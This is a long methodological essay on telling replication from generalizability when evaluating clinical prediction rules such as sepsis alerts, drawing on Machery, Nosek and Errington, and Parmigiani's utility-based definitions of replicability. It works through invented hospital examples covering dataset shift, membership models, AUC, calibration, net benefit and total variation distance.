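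The committee ties replicability to the "same" scientific question and generalizability to a "similar" one, which suggests a way to separate the two. But a few lines earlier, it counts a new study of "the same or a similar" question as a replication.

A test of a sepsis rule in a second hospital can therefore be called either a replication or a test of generalizability. The choice matters most when the result is bad. Suppose a rule has an AUC of 0.85 in the hospital where its developer built it and 0.70 in another. The result counts against the developer's claim if the test was a replication, but if it was a test of generalizability, the developer can reply that the claim is true but holds in fewer places.

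### Sampling the same population again

In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), the philosopher Edouard Machery defines a replication as an experiment that takes a new sample of whatever the original experiment treated as random. Everything that the original researchers set deliberately stays the same. If a study changes one of these fixed parts, or samples from a different target population (the group from which a study takes its sample), he calls it an extension.

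*The Quantification of Replicability* (Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani, 2026) applies this distinction to four parts of a study: units, treatments, observations and setting. In a sepsis test, the units are patients. The nearest thing to a treatment is the rule with its input variables. The observations are the hospital's way of establishing who had sepsis, and the setting is the hospital with its routines. Usually only the units are random, so a test on new patients from the same hospital is a replication, and a test at a second hospital is an extension, however similar the hospitals are. The test at the second hospital could count as a replication if the original researchers had drawn their hospitals at random from a list and the assessor drew again from the same list. Using whichever hospitals will share their records doesn't meet this condition.

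Machery's distinction between replication and extension has a practical advantage because the two answer different questions. A replication tests a finding's reliability, meaning whether it would recur in new samples if nothing else changed, while an extension tests the range of conditions in which it holds. If an AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.70 in a second hospital, the original figure may have been a fluke or the hospitals may differ. Testing the rule on new patients from the first hospital helps distinguish these explanations.

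Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, object that Machery is too restrictive about what researchers may generalize from a replication, and that he misunderstands how random sampling relates to generalizability. Hospital data give this objection some support. Hospitals don't draw their patients at random, so next year's admissions are not strictly a new sample from last year's population, but a good result next year is still evidence that the rule works.

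Machery also concludes that psychologists should stop arguing about whether "direct" replications, which repeat the original methods, are worth more than "conceptual" ones, which use different methods. In *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, Matarese calls this a misleading "semantic shift". A buyer who learns that a test in a second hospital is now called an extension rather than a replication still doesn't know how much weight to give it.

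### A result that could count against the claim

In *What is replication?*, Nosek and Errington (2020) base their definition on the claim instead of the sample. A replication, they write, is a study "for which any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim. A consistent result must raise confidence in the claim, and an inconsistent one must lower it. If researchers would count a consistent result as support but would not count an inconsistent one against the claim, they are testing generalizability.

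No two studies are identical, so on this view every replication also tests whether the finding generalizes to slightly new conditions. But not every test of generalization is a replication, because the original researchers may have claimed nothing about the new conditions. The table compares the two accounts for a rule that a developer built in hospital A and claims will work for adults in any hospital.

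| Test | Machery | Nosek and Errington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New adult patients in hospital A | Replication | Replication |
| Adults in hospital B, same definition of sepsis | Extension | Replication |
| Adults in hospital B, another definition of sepsis | Extension | Replication only if the claim covers both definitions |
| Patients in a children's hospital | Extension | Test of generalizability |

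Defining replication by the claim being tested avoids arguments about whether a team copied the original study closely enough. Nosek and Errington, who propose this definition, ask whether researchers who repeat an American study in the Philippines would have to run it in English. If the claim is about people in general, insisting on English would make the test worse. The definition also applies to studies of events that nobody can repeat, such as earthquakes and elections.

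Whether a study counts as a replication can change later. Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for experiments on frogs suggesting that nerves pass on signals chemically. Later attempts to repeat them failed, including some of Loewi's own, until researchers realised that he had used winter frogs and that the hearts of summer frogs respond less to the chemical. The apparent failed replications were therefore studies of something slightly different. Nosek and Errington regard this as progress, and in Loewi's case further experiments supported the explanation. A vendor who blames a bad result on some peculiarity of the hospital should also have to test that explanation, by predicting which other hospitals will show the problem and then checking them.

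The definition helps little when the claim is vague. If a developer never states where a rule should work, a bad result in another hospital does not contradict the developer's claim. Nosek and Errington accept that people will disagree about which studies are replications. The assessor's plan should therefore state where the developer intends the rule to work, with the developer's agreement if possible.

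### Informed agreement, and a matter of degree

Parmigiani leaves the choice of suitable studies to agreement among informed people, who can weigh details that no general definition would cover. Once they have accepted a dataset, he doesn't excuse a poor result because the patients were different. Any variation between studies in the joint behaviour of features and outcomes "can and should challenge replicability". This standard is hard on developers, but a hospital that buys the rule has to use it on its own patients.

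The approach depends on people being able to agree. Parmigiani acknowledges that even agreement about what was observed depends on shared goals, values and theories, and gives predictions of mental health and of "subversive political behavior" as examples. People from different countries might reject each other's data on subversion even if they accept the same data on infections.

Alongi and colleagues, who include Parmigiani, keep Machery's criterion but turn it into a scale based on between-study heterogeneity, which is how much the true results vary from study to study, apart from sampling error. With no heterogeneity, the studies sample the same target population and are replications. As heterogeneity grows, the populations become related but non-identical, and eventually the studies are extensions. If the baseline, meaning the average outcome, differs between two studies, the comparison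 is an extension even when the effect of interest is the same.

Their example is a family of drugs that all supposedly block the same molecule. The first study tests the drug on the market, and later studies test variants of it. The later studies are replications if the variants are biologically indistinguishable from the original, and extensions if the variants work slightly differently. Nobody knows which they are when the studies begin. A statistical model can estimate the true heterogeneity, but it is never known exactly.

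The scale lets researchers compare results without classifying the studies first. If the results disagree, they then have to find out why. If one study was imprecise or faulty, another study is needed. If the true results differ, the disagreement is a finding, and repeating the study won't remove it.

Alongi and colleagues developed this scheme for the effect of one variable on another, so an assessor would have to adapt it to a rule's AUC. The assessor also has to look at the data to find out what differs between two hospitals, because a single figure for heterogeneity doesn't show this.

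### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine-learning researchers use the term dataset shift for a difference between studies in p(x, y), the joint distribution of the features x and the outcome y. This distribution can be factored in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

For a sepsis rule, p(x) is the distribution of features among patients, and p(y | x) is the risk of sepsis for patients with given features. In the other factorisation, p(y) is how common sepsis is, and p(x | y) is the distribution of features among patients with sepsis and among those without it.

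In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so patients with the same features have different risks across studies.

The table uses an invented example to show how these shifts affect a rule. Fever is the only feature, and the rule flags every patient who has one. Hospital A has 1,000 patients, and each of the other columns describes a hospital of the same size that differs from A by one kind of shift.

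| | Hospital A | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with fever | 200 | 400 | 150 | 200 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 120 | 240 | 60 | 80 |
| Patients without fever | 800 | 600 | 850 | 800 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 80 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| All sepsis cases | 200 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Specificity | 90% | 77% | 90% | 85% |
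| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Under covariate shift, twice as many patients have a fever, but a fever still means a 60% risk of sepsis. Sensitivity and specificity change, but the share of alerts that are correct does not. Under label shift, sepsis is half as common, and the share of alerts that are correct falls to 40%, while sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same. An assessor who looked only at AUC would miss that fall. For the same reason, Parmigiani warns that analyses conditional on the outcome, including ROC curves, can overlook failures that matter in practice.

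Under concept shift, fever is a weaker sign of sepsis than at hospital A, and every performance measure in the table is worse. The two hospitals have the same number of patients with fever and the same number of sepsis cases, so a summary of their patient characteristics would look identical.

Definitions of concept shift vary. Parmigiani defines it as a change in p(y | x), which would also cover the label-shift column, where the risk for a patient with fever drops from 60% to 40%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) requires both p(y | x) and p(x | y) to change. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) requires p(y | x) to change while p(x) stays the same. The concept-shift column meets all three definitions, but real data may not. It is therefore safer to state which distributions changed than to rely on the term.

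The COVID-19 pandemic similarly changed what a fever indicated. Parmigiani recounts that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model in April 2020 because of frequent false alerts associated with COVID-19. Fever and sepsis were related differently in patients with COVID-19 than in most patients in the training data. Machery would have to call a test of the model there that spring an extension, although the hospital and the rule were the same as before.

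The kind of shift also depends on which features the rule uses. If the risk of sepsis stayed constant for each combination of fever and COVID-19 status, an increase in COVID-19 patients would be covariate shift for a rule that used both features but concept shift for a rule that used only fever.

Real studies seldom differ in only one way. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient as assumptions for common tasks, and it analyses a type of shift that includes both. Another common pattern is subpopulation shift, where two hospitals have the same groups of patients in different proportions. For example, one may have a larger cancer ward than the other.

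### When the procedures differ

p(x, y) can change even when the patients don't differ, because features and outcomes reach the assessor as records, and hospitals keep records in different ways. Assessors should look for differences in procedure separately, because a hospital can often change a procedure but can't easily change who its patients are.

Instruments and how people use them are one source of trouble. In the VA's test of eye-disease algorithms, staff at one of the two sites dilated patients' pupils less often before photographing the retina. The value of the algorithms differed between the sites, and the investigators attributed this partly to image quality and partly to the patients. More frequent dilation might remove the difference in image quality but not the difference in patients. Laboratories in the ovarian cancer project also differed in how they used their equipment.

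Hospitals may also define the outcome differently. Suppose hospital A applies a formula to laboratory results to decide who had sepsis, while hospital B counts only patients whose doctors entered the diagnosis. If doctors miss some cases, B will appear to have less sepsis than A even if the true rates are equal, and the difference will look like label shift. If the doctors mostly miss patients without a fever, p(x | y) will also change, because a larger share of the patients recorded as having sepsis will have a fever. When B's laboratory results are available, the assessor can apply A's formula to them to see how much of the difference remains.

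Referral patterns determine which patients reach a hospital. Parmigiani lists them among the differences between the tuberculosis studies in Nepal and Cameroon. These patterns can make a useful feature nearly useless, even when the rule and the disease stay the same. If local clinics send only people with an abnormal blood test to hospital, almost every patient there will have an abnormal result, and a rule that relies on the test will have trouble ranking them.

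Missing data can have a similar effect. For example, a rule might use lactate, a common blood measurement in suspected sepsis, and replace missing results with the average from the training hospitals. If hospital A measures lactate in 90% of patients and hospital B in 30%, the rule will use that average for 10% of A's patients and 70% of B's. The assessor can compare the hospitals using only patients whose lactate was measured, but doctors tend to order tests for patients they are worried about, so this group won't be typical of either hospital.

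### Can a model tell the two groups of patients apart?

Researchers who build clinical prediction models have their own terms for this border. *Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (Justice, Covinsky and Berlin, 1999) divides generalizability into reproducibility and transportability. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) explains that a model is reproducible if it is accurate enough in new samples from the same target population, and transportable if it performs well in different but related populations.

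This sense of "reproducible", which the National Academies would call replicable, remains common in medicine, for example in the guide *Developing clinical prediction models*.

Debray and colleagues point out that a study on outside data may test very little transportability if the new patients closely resemble the old ones. To measure the resemblance, they pool the development and validation samples and train a logistic regression, which they call a membership model, to predict which sample each patient came from. Its inputs include at least the outcome and the features of the original prediction model.

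The AUC of the membership model shows how well it separates the two groups. An AUC of 0.5 means that the model can't tell them apart, so the test is similar to testing on the original population. An AUC near 1 means that the groups hardly overlap. According to *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which used the method on a model for patients with brain haemorrhages, high AUCs for both the membership model and the prediction model mean that the prediction model discriminated well despite large differences between the groups.

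Debray and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein. They built the model on 1,295 patients in primary care and tested it on three other samples.

| | Development | Validation 1 | Validation 2 | Validation 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting | Primary care | Primary care | Primary care | Secondary care |
| Patients | 1,295 | 791 | 1,028 | 1,756 |
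| Patients with thrombosis | 22% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| AUC of membership model | – | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| AUC of thrombosis model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The thrombosis model ranked patients better in the two less similar samples than in the original one. Debray and colleagues had expected this, because predicted risks varied more in those samples, which makes high-risk and low-risk patients easier to separate.

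In the most similar sample, the predicted risks were too high. On average, a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an actual risk of roughly 20%. A membership AUC close to 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration. Debray and colleagues suggest correcting the predictions by adjusting the model's intercept, a constant that raises or lowers all the predicted risks, although the result would be a new prediction rule.

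A membership model may also barely detect the shift that most reduces the rule's AUC, as the invented hospitals show. A model comparing hospital A with the covariate-shift hospital would have an AUC of 0.60, although the share of correct alerts is the same in both. For the label-shift hospital, the AUC would be 0.55. For the concept-shift hospital, where the rule's AUC suffers most, a simple logistic regression with separate weights for fever and sepsis would have an AUC of exactly 0.50, because the two hospitals have the same number of patients with fever and the same number with sepsis. Adding a term for patients who have both conditions would raise it only to 0.55.

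Debray and colleagues mention other limits. The method needs individual records from the development sample, which outsiders often can't get, though means and covariances can serve as a rough substitute. A membership model can overfit, picking up chance differences between the samples. It also can't detect differences in variables it doesn't include, or in how researchers recruited patients.

### State the range, and keep the claim inside it

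It is more useful for an assessor to report how the studies differ along named dimensions, and to limit the claim to the range they cover, than to decide where replication ends and generalization begins. Readers can then apply whichever boundary they prefer, Machery's or Nosek and Errington's.

Justice and colleagues note that a new study may differ from the original in the period or place its patients come from, how researchers collected the data, how severe the disease is, and how long a time the prediction covers. An assessor can add to this list how common the outcome is, how patients reached the hospital, how much data is missing, and, if the records allow it, the AUC of a membership model. The list can't be complete, because a single study may involve hundreds or thousands of choices, many of them barely conscious, as the National Academies note. The assessor should therefore concentrate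 on those most likely to affect the rule's inputs or the recorded outcome.

For Wong and colleagues' study of the Epic model, the claim might be: "In four US health systems where 1.8% to 6.4% of visits involved sepsis, and where each site had tuned the model on its own past patients, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92." A hospital that skips the tuning, or where 12% of visits involve sepsis, can tell that the claim does not cover it.

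Many studies will cover only a narrow range of populations and settings. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, most external validations use data that were already available or easy to collect locally, but researchers should aim to use data from the population and setting where people plan to use the model. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends testing a model in many places and over time, and argues that even then nobody can definitively call it externally valid.

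A range for each dimension can also make the evidence look broader than it is, because the studies may not include every combination. A rule may do well with elderly patients in one hospital and with a new type of blood analyser in another, but never have been tested on elderly patients whose blood went through that analyser.

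## Choosing which results must agree

After fixing the studies and the range of conditions they cover, the assessor chooses which results have to match. Alongi and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Tyner and others that applied thirteen measures of replication success to one set of studies from the social and behavioural sciences. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the measure.

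Parmigiani bases the choice on the decision the user makes with the rule's predictions. In his framework, results agree when acting on those predictions is worth about the same to the user in every study.

### What a prediction is worth to a user

The user sees a prediction φ(x) for a patient with features x and chooses an action a, such as starting antibiotics or waiting. A utility function U(a, x, y) gives the value of that action if the patient's outcome turns out to be y. Since the user doesn't know y yet, they need a decision function δ, which turns each prediction into an action. The best decision function, δ*, has the highest expected utility:

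δ* = argmax E_π[U(δ(φ(x)), x, y)]

Here π is the user's own probability distribution for features and outcomes. (The published formula has "max" where it should have "argmax", since δ* is a function and a maximum would be a number.) Parmigiani keeps π the same for every study, so the user follows the same policy in all of them.

For example, suppose a missed sepsis case has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. If a patient's risk of sepsis is r, waiting has an expected loss of 10r and treating has an expected loss of 1 − r, so the user should treat when r is above 1/11, or about 9%. If both errors have a loss of 1, the threshold is 50%.

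The assessor applies δ* to all nₖ patients in study k and averages the results:

Uₖ = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ U(δ*(φ(xᵢₖ)), xᵢₖ, yᵢₖ)

Many rules only give a yes or a no. For these, Parmigiani describes a simple utility function that charges for the two kinds of error and gives 0 for a correct prediction. The average utility becomes

Uₖ = u₀₁ f₀₁ + u₁₀ f₁₀

In each subscript, the first digit is the prediction and the second is the outcome. Among all patients in study k, f₀₁ is the share who have sepsis but were not flagged by the rule, and f₁₀ is the share who were flagged but do not have sepsis. The values assigned to these two errors, u₀₁ and u₁₀, are negative.

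The table shows an invented rule in two hospitals where sepsis is not equally common.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 10% | 20% |
| Sepsis, flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Sepsis, missed | 20 | 40 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 810 | 720 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 67% |

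Two people use the alerts. A doctor treats the patients the rule flags, and she assigns a loss of 10 to a missed case and 1 to a false alarm. A recruiter for a drug trial visits the same patients to see whether they can enrol. He loses one recruit when the rule misses a patient and wastes one visit when it raises a false alarm, and he assigns each a loss of 1.

The doctor's average utility is −10 × 0.02 − 1 × 0.09 = −0.29 in Hospital 1 and −10 × 0.04 − 1 × 0.08 = −0.48 in Hospital 2. The recruiter's is −0.11 in Hospital 1 and −0.12 in Hospital 2.

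### Absolute and relative tolerance

Parmigiani calls a rule ε-replicable in absolute utility if the largest difference between any two studies is at most ε:

max |Uⱼ − Uₖ| ≤ ε

The difference is 0.19 for the doctor and 0.01 for the recruiter. With ε = 0.1, the rule is replicable for the recruiter but not for the doctor, although it made the same predictions for the same patients.

Because sensitivity and specificity are equal in the two hospitals, the doctor's difference comes entirely from prevalence. It equals the gap in prevalence times the extra expected loss from a patient with sepsis compared with one without, or 0.10 × (10 × 0.20 − 1 × 0.10) = 0.19. The rule would pass at ε = 0.1 for anyone who thinks a missed case is at most 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. It would also pass for the doctor if prevalence differed by no more than about 5 percentage points between the hospitals.

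The tolerance needs a unit. Here it is one false alarm, so ε = 0.1 allows a difference worth 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients. If the doctor wrote her losses as 1 and 0.1 instead of 10 and 1, she would make the same decisions, but the difference would shrink to 0.019 and the rule would pass. Parmigiani notes that an assessor who wants a verdict for several users must either put their utilities on a comparable scale or give each user a separate tolerance.

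Published studies seldom measure utility directly. In the VA's test of eye-disease algorithms, the closest measure was the "value per encounter", the estimated price at which an algorithm would break even if the VA used it. In the study of sepsis alerts before and during the pandemic, the assessors compared how many patients set off alerts each day. In the invented hospitals, 17% and 24% of patients would set off alerts. A ward could use these figures to estimate how busy the alerts will keep it, but not how many of them are right.

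With the doctor's weights for false alarms and missed cases, her average utility would be about −0.33 at Michigan, −0.37 at Oregon, −0.20 at Emory and −0.11 at MetroHealth, the four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested the Epic model. The utilities at Michigan and Oregon are close, even though 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 26% at Oregon, because Michigan's additional false alarms roughly offset its fewer missed cases. The largest difference, 0.26, is between Oregon and MetroHealth.

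Using the largest difference makes the definition strict, because one unusual hospital is enough to fail a rule. Adding a hospital can raise the largest difference but never lower it, so a vendor who tests in 2 hospitals has a better chance of passing than one who tests in 24. Parmigiani suggests also displaying the difference for every pair of studies, which would show whether one hospital is responsible. For effects such as a drug's benefit, Alongi and colleagues let the assessor require agreement among at least k of the studies instead of all of them, and report a probability of agreement instead of a pass or fail.

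Parmigiani's second definition divides each difference by the average of the two utilities. A rule is ε-replicable in relative utility if

max 2|Uⱼ − Uₖ| / (Uⱼ + Uₖ) ≤ ε

This works when utilities are positive, but error costs make them negative, so the left-hand side can't be above zero. For the doctor it is 0.38 / (−0.77) = −0.49, which passes at any tolerance. Any rule that makes errors would pass, however much its results varied. The preprint and the published article both use this denominator.

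Replacing the denominator with |Uⱼ| + |Uₖ| corrects the sign. The relative difference is then 0.49 for the doctor and 0.09 for the recruiter, so at ε = 0.1 the rule again passes only for the recruiter.

The corrected version still depends on where the utility scale has its zero. If the recruiter counts correct predictions instead of errors, the utilities change from −0.11 and −0.12 to 0.89 and 0.88. The relative difference then falls from 8.7% to 1.1%, although the information is the same. Relative differences have the advantage of not depending on the unit, but with error costs an absolute difference in a stated unit is easier to interpret.

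### Consistently poor rules and dominance

Suppose someone replaces the rule with one that flags every patient. The doctor no longer misses anyone, but she gets 900 false alarms in Hospital 1 and 800 in Hospital 2, so her average utilities are −0.90 and −0.80. These differ by 0.10, so flagging everyone is replicable at ε = 0.1. The original rule is not, even though it gives her much higher utility in both hospitals.

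Alongi and colleagues point out that two estimates may match because they reflect the same real effect or because they contain the same error. If both hospitals fail to record mild cases of sepsis, the rule's results may match and be wrong in both places.

Parmigiani's definition of dominance takes the level of utility into account. One rule dominates another if its average utility is at least as high in every study and its largest difference in average utility between studies is no bigger. The table applies this definition to the doctor's utilities for four invented rules.

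| Rule | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everyone | −0.90 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Original rule | −0.29 | −0.48 | 0.19 |
| More sensitive rule | −0.19 | −0.28 | 0.09 |
| Rule tuned to Hospital 1 | −0.09 | −0.38 | 0.29 |

The more sensitive rule catches 90% of sepsis cases with the same specificity as the original, and it dominates both the original and flagging everyone. The original rule doesn't dominate flagging everyone, because its results vary more. So an assessor can use dominance to detect a consistently poor rule only if they have a better rule to compare it with, and that rule is at least as consistent.

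The rule tuned to Hospital 1 misses 5 cases and gives 40 false alarms there, compared with 30 missed cases and 80 false alarms in Hospital 2. It is better than the original in both hospitals but doesn't dominate it, because the improvement is much larger in Hospital 1. A doctor in either hospital would still prefer it to the original. Parmigiani considers giving assessors their own utility function, which would let them trade accuracy against consistency. He thinks this could be too restrictive in some applications, since an assessor of a public health rule also wants the rule's utility to be high.

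More simply, the assessor can set a minimum standard that requires the rule to do better in every hospital than both flagging everyone and flagging no one. This check is a form of validation. Flagging no one would give the doctor a loss of 1.00 in Hospital 1 and 2.00 in Hospital 2, so the original rule meets the standard in both.

### Why ROC analysis misses the doctor's problem

The two hospitals differ by label shift, so they share the same point on an ROC plot, with a false-alarm rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 80%. The doctor's loss from errors is nevertheless 66% higher per patient in Hospital 2.

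The reason becomes clear when the binary formula is written in terms of sensitivity and specificity:

Uₖ = u₀₁ × (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + u₁₀ × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Prevalence appears in both terms but not in an ROC curve, so Parmigiani concludes that no measure based only on sensitivity and specificity can be a special case of his definition. The same applies to the C-index, a measure similar to the AUC that the ovarian cancer project used for survival times.

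He does see an ROC curve as a possible first step towards assessing a rule for many hypothetical users at once, because each pair of error costs implies a best threshold. Calculating the utility for any one user still requires the prevalence.

Others defend the AUC (also called AUROC) as a measure only of discrimination, the ability to separate patients who have a disease from those who don't. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 measures and found "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They were answering critics who distrust the AUC when a disease is rare, and replied that discrimination was never supposed to reflect the consequences of errors. Parmigiani also calls assessing discrimination a "useful but more limited goal".

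If a vendor claims only that its rule ranks patients well, which is what the manager with six monitored beds needs, the AUC is the right result to compare. Stable sensitivity and specificity also let the doctor predict her utility at other hospitals. With the figures from Hospital 1, her average utility at prevalence p is −(0.1 + 1.9p), which correctly gives −0.48 for Hospital 2. The drop therefore comes from the higher prevalence of sepsis, and the rule detects sepsis as well as before. Her utility is still lower, so the assessor should report both the drop and the stable sensitivity and specificity.

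Van Calster and colleagues agree that the AUC is incomplete and say that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. They recommend reporting the AUC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the disease.

**Calibration** would reveal the difference between the two hospitals. Suppose the rule reports a risk of 47% for flagged patients and 2.4% for the rest, which is correct in Hospital 1. In Hospital 2, these risks predict about 131 sepsis cases, but 200 patients have sepsis, so the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.52. Van Calster and colleagues call agreement between these totals "mean calibration", the least demanding of four levels. The most demanding, "strong calibration", requires correct risks for every combination of features, which they consider unachievable in practice.

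Miscalibration affects a decision only if it moves a patient's predicted risk across the user's threshold. The true risks in Hospital 2 are 67% for flagged patients and 5% for the others. The doctor's threshold is 9%, so she would make the same choices with the true risks as with the reported ones. The recruiter's threshold is 50%, so if he trusts the reported 47%, he will skip the flagged patients, although visiting them would be worthwhile.

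**Net benefit** measures whether using a rule is better than a simple policy such as treating nobody. If t is the risk above which the user would act, then

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor is 1/10 for the doctor and 1 for the recruiter. Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor, following the alerts | 0.071 | 0.152 |
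| Doctor, treating everyone | 0.010 | 0.120 |
| Recruiter, following the alerts | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Recruiter, visiting everyone | −0.80 | −0.60 |

The rule is replicable for the recruiter at ε = 0.1, but he would do slightly better in Hospital 1 by ignoring the alerts, because only 47% of them are correct there. Following the alerts is his best policy only if he expects a prevalence above 1 in 9, or about 11%. For someone who expects a lower prevalence, Parmigiani's δ* would be to ignore the alerts in both hospitals.

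The doctor's average utility is higher in Hospital 1, but her net benefit is higher in Hospital 2. Errors reduce her utility more in Hospital 2, but the rule also prevents more harm there because there are more cases to catch. The difference between the hospitals is also larger in net benefit. Net benefit is measured in true positives, each worth 10 false alarms to her, so the difference of 0.081 is equivalent to 0.81 false alarms, compared with 0.19 for average utility.

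This shows that the utility-based definition is incomplete. Subtracting 10 for every missed case leads to the same decision for every patient as adding 10 for every detected case. But the two methods produce different averages when prevalence differs, and at ε = 0.5 they would lead to opposite conclusions about replicability. The assessor must therefore specify whether to compare the losses that remain or the gains from using the rule.

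Some researchers divide net benefit by prevalence to compare populations. For the doctor this gives 0.71 and 0.76, which makes the hospitals look nearly alike. Van Calster and colleagues report the objection that prevalence is an important part of clinical utility, so dividing by it makes the result harder to interpret. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) raises the separate concern that ordinary net benefit assumes a rule's future patients will resemble those in the test, and defines a version that adjusts for changes in prevalence.

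ADNEX shows how far these measures can diverge. It estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of about 0.43, so ADNEX added little at that threshold despite its very good AUC.

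All of these measures take the recorded outcomes as given, but in a hospital that already uses the rule, the predictions may have influenced those outcomes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies and still have good discrimination or calibration after deployment. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to die, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. If doctors at two hospitals respond this way, the hospitals' results could agree because withholding treatment made the predictions come true at both.

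### Agreement for every possible user

Some rules have no particular user yet, and others, such as those in smartphone apps, have a great many users with different goals. For these Parmigiani proposes comparing whole distributions. Let Fₖ be the joint distribution of predictions, features and outcomes in study k, and let D be a measure of the distance between two distributions. A rule is ε-replicable in distance if

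max D(Fⱼ, Fₖ) ≤ ε

He suggests the total variation distance as one option. For data in categories, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares in each category. If users care only about alerts and outcomes, there are four categories, and the distance between the invented hospitals is

½ × (|0.08 − 0.16| + |0.02 − 0.04| + |0.09 − 0.08| + |0.81 − 0.72|) = 0.10

Under total variation, the rule passes at ε = 0.1, although it failed for the doctor at a tolerance of 0.1. The two tolerances have different units. Total variation is a share of patients, from 0 to 1, while the doctor's utility is measured in false alarms.

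The distance nevertheless limits how much any user's utility can differ. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of patients in category i in the two hospitals and uᵢ the utility of that category, with m the lowest utility and M the highest. Then

U₁ − U₂ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) uᵢ = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(uᵢ − m)

Subtracting m changes nothing, because both sets of shares add up to 1. Leaving out the categories where pᵢ is smaller than qᵢ removes only terms that are zero or negative, so the sum can't get smaller. In the remaining categories, uᵢ − m is at most M − m, and the differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to the total variation distance. The same argument works with the hospitals swapped, so

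|U₁ − U₂| ≤ (M − m) × total variation distance

The doctor's utilities run from −10 to 0, so her difference can be at most 10 × 0.10 = 1.0, and it is actually 0.19. For the recruiter the limit is 1 × 0.10 = 0.10, so the distance alone guarantees that the rule is replicable for him at ε = 0.1. The doctor would have the same guarantee only if the distance were 0.01 or less.

The limit is loose for the doctor because most of the change is in patients whom the rule classified correctly, and she gives all of those a utility of 0. Someone who lost 10 for every patient with sepsis, flagged or not, would reach the limit exactly, with averages of −1 and −2. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) describes a family of distances, each the largest difference in averages over some class of functions. For total variation,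 the class contains every function within fixed bounds. The paper uses bounds of −1 and 1, which makes its total variation distances twice as large as those here. In Parmigiani's setting, total variation measures the disagreement for the worst-affected user among those whose utilities stay within a given range.

If the distance is zero, every user gets exactly the same average utility in both studies, because the average depends only on the distribution. Parmigiani writes in the proof that one study must then consist of several copies of the other. That isn't quite right, since one study could contain two copies of a group of patients and the other could contain three, but the result still holds.

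The reverse is not true. A third hospital could have 20 missed cases and 90 false alarms per 1,000 patients, as Hospital 1 does, but 180 detected cases instead of 80. The doctor's utility is −0.29 at both hospitals, so her results agree exactly, but the total variation distance is 0.10.

Total variation distance is hard to estimate from continuous data. If a rule uses temperatures and blood results measured to many decimal places, no patient in one hospital will have exactly the same values as a patient in the other. The distance between the two sets of records is then 1, the maximum. *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) notes that this always happens with continuous distributions. Even two random halves of one hospital's patients would have a distance of 1. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that collecting more data doesn't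 make this estimate converge on the true distance.

One solution is to group the values into bins, for example ten bands of predicted risk for patients with sepsis and the same ten for those without. Merging bins can only reduce the distance or leave it unchanged, so a developer could hide a bad result by choosing wide enough bins. The assessor should therefore choose the bins before seeing the data. Very narrow bins contain few patients each, so chance differences inflate the distance.

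A classifier can also be used to estimate total variation distance. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this because two distributions are far apart if a model can tell which of them a case came from. If a classifier has an error rate R on equal numbers of cases from each, the distance is at least 1 − 2R. In the invented hospitals, the best guess is Hospital 2 for a patient with sepsis and Hospital 1 for anyone else. This guess is wrong 45% of the time, which gives 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, the exact distance. The membership models of Debray and colleagues could be used as the classifier if the assessor tested them on patients not used to train them. A weak classifier gives a low minimum even when the hospitals differ greatly, so this method can show that two studies are far apart but not that they are close.

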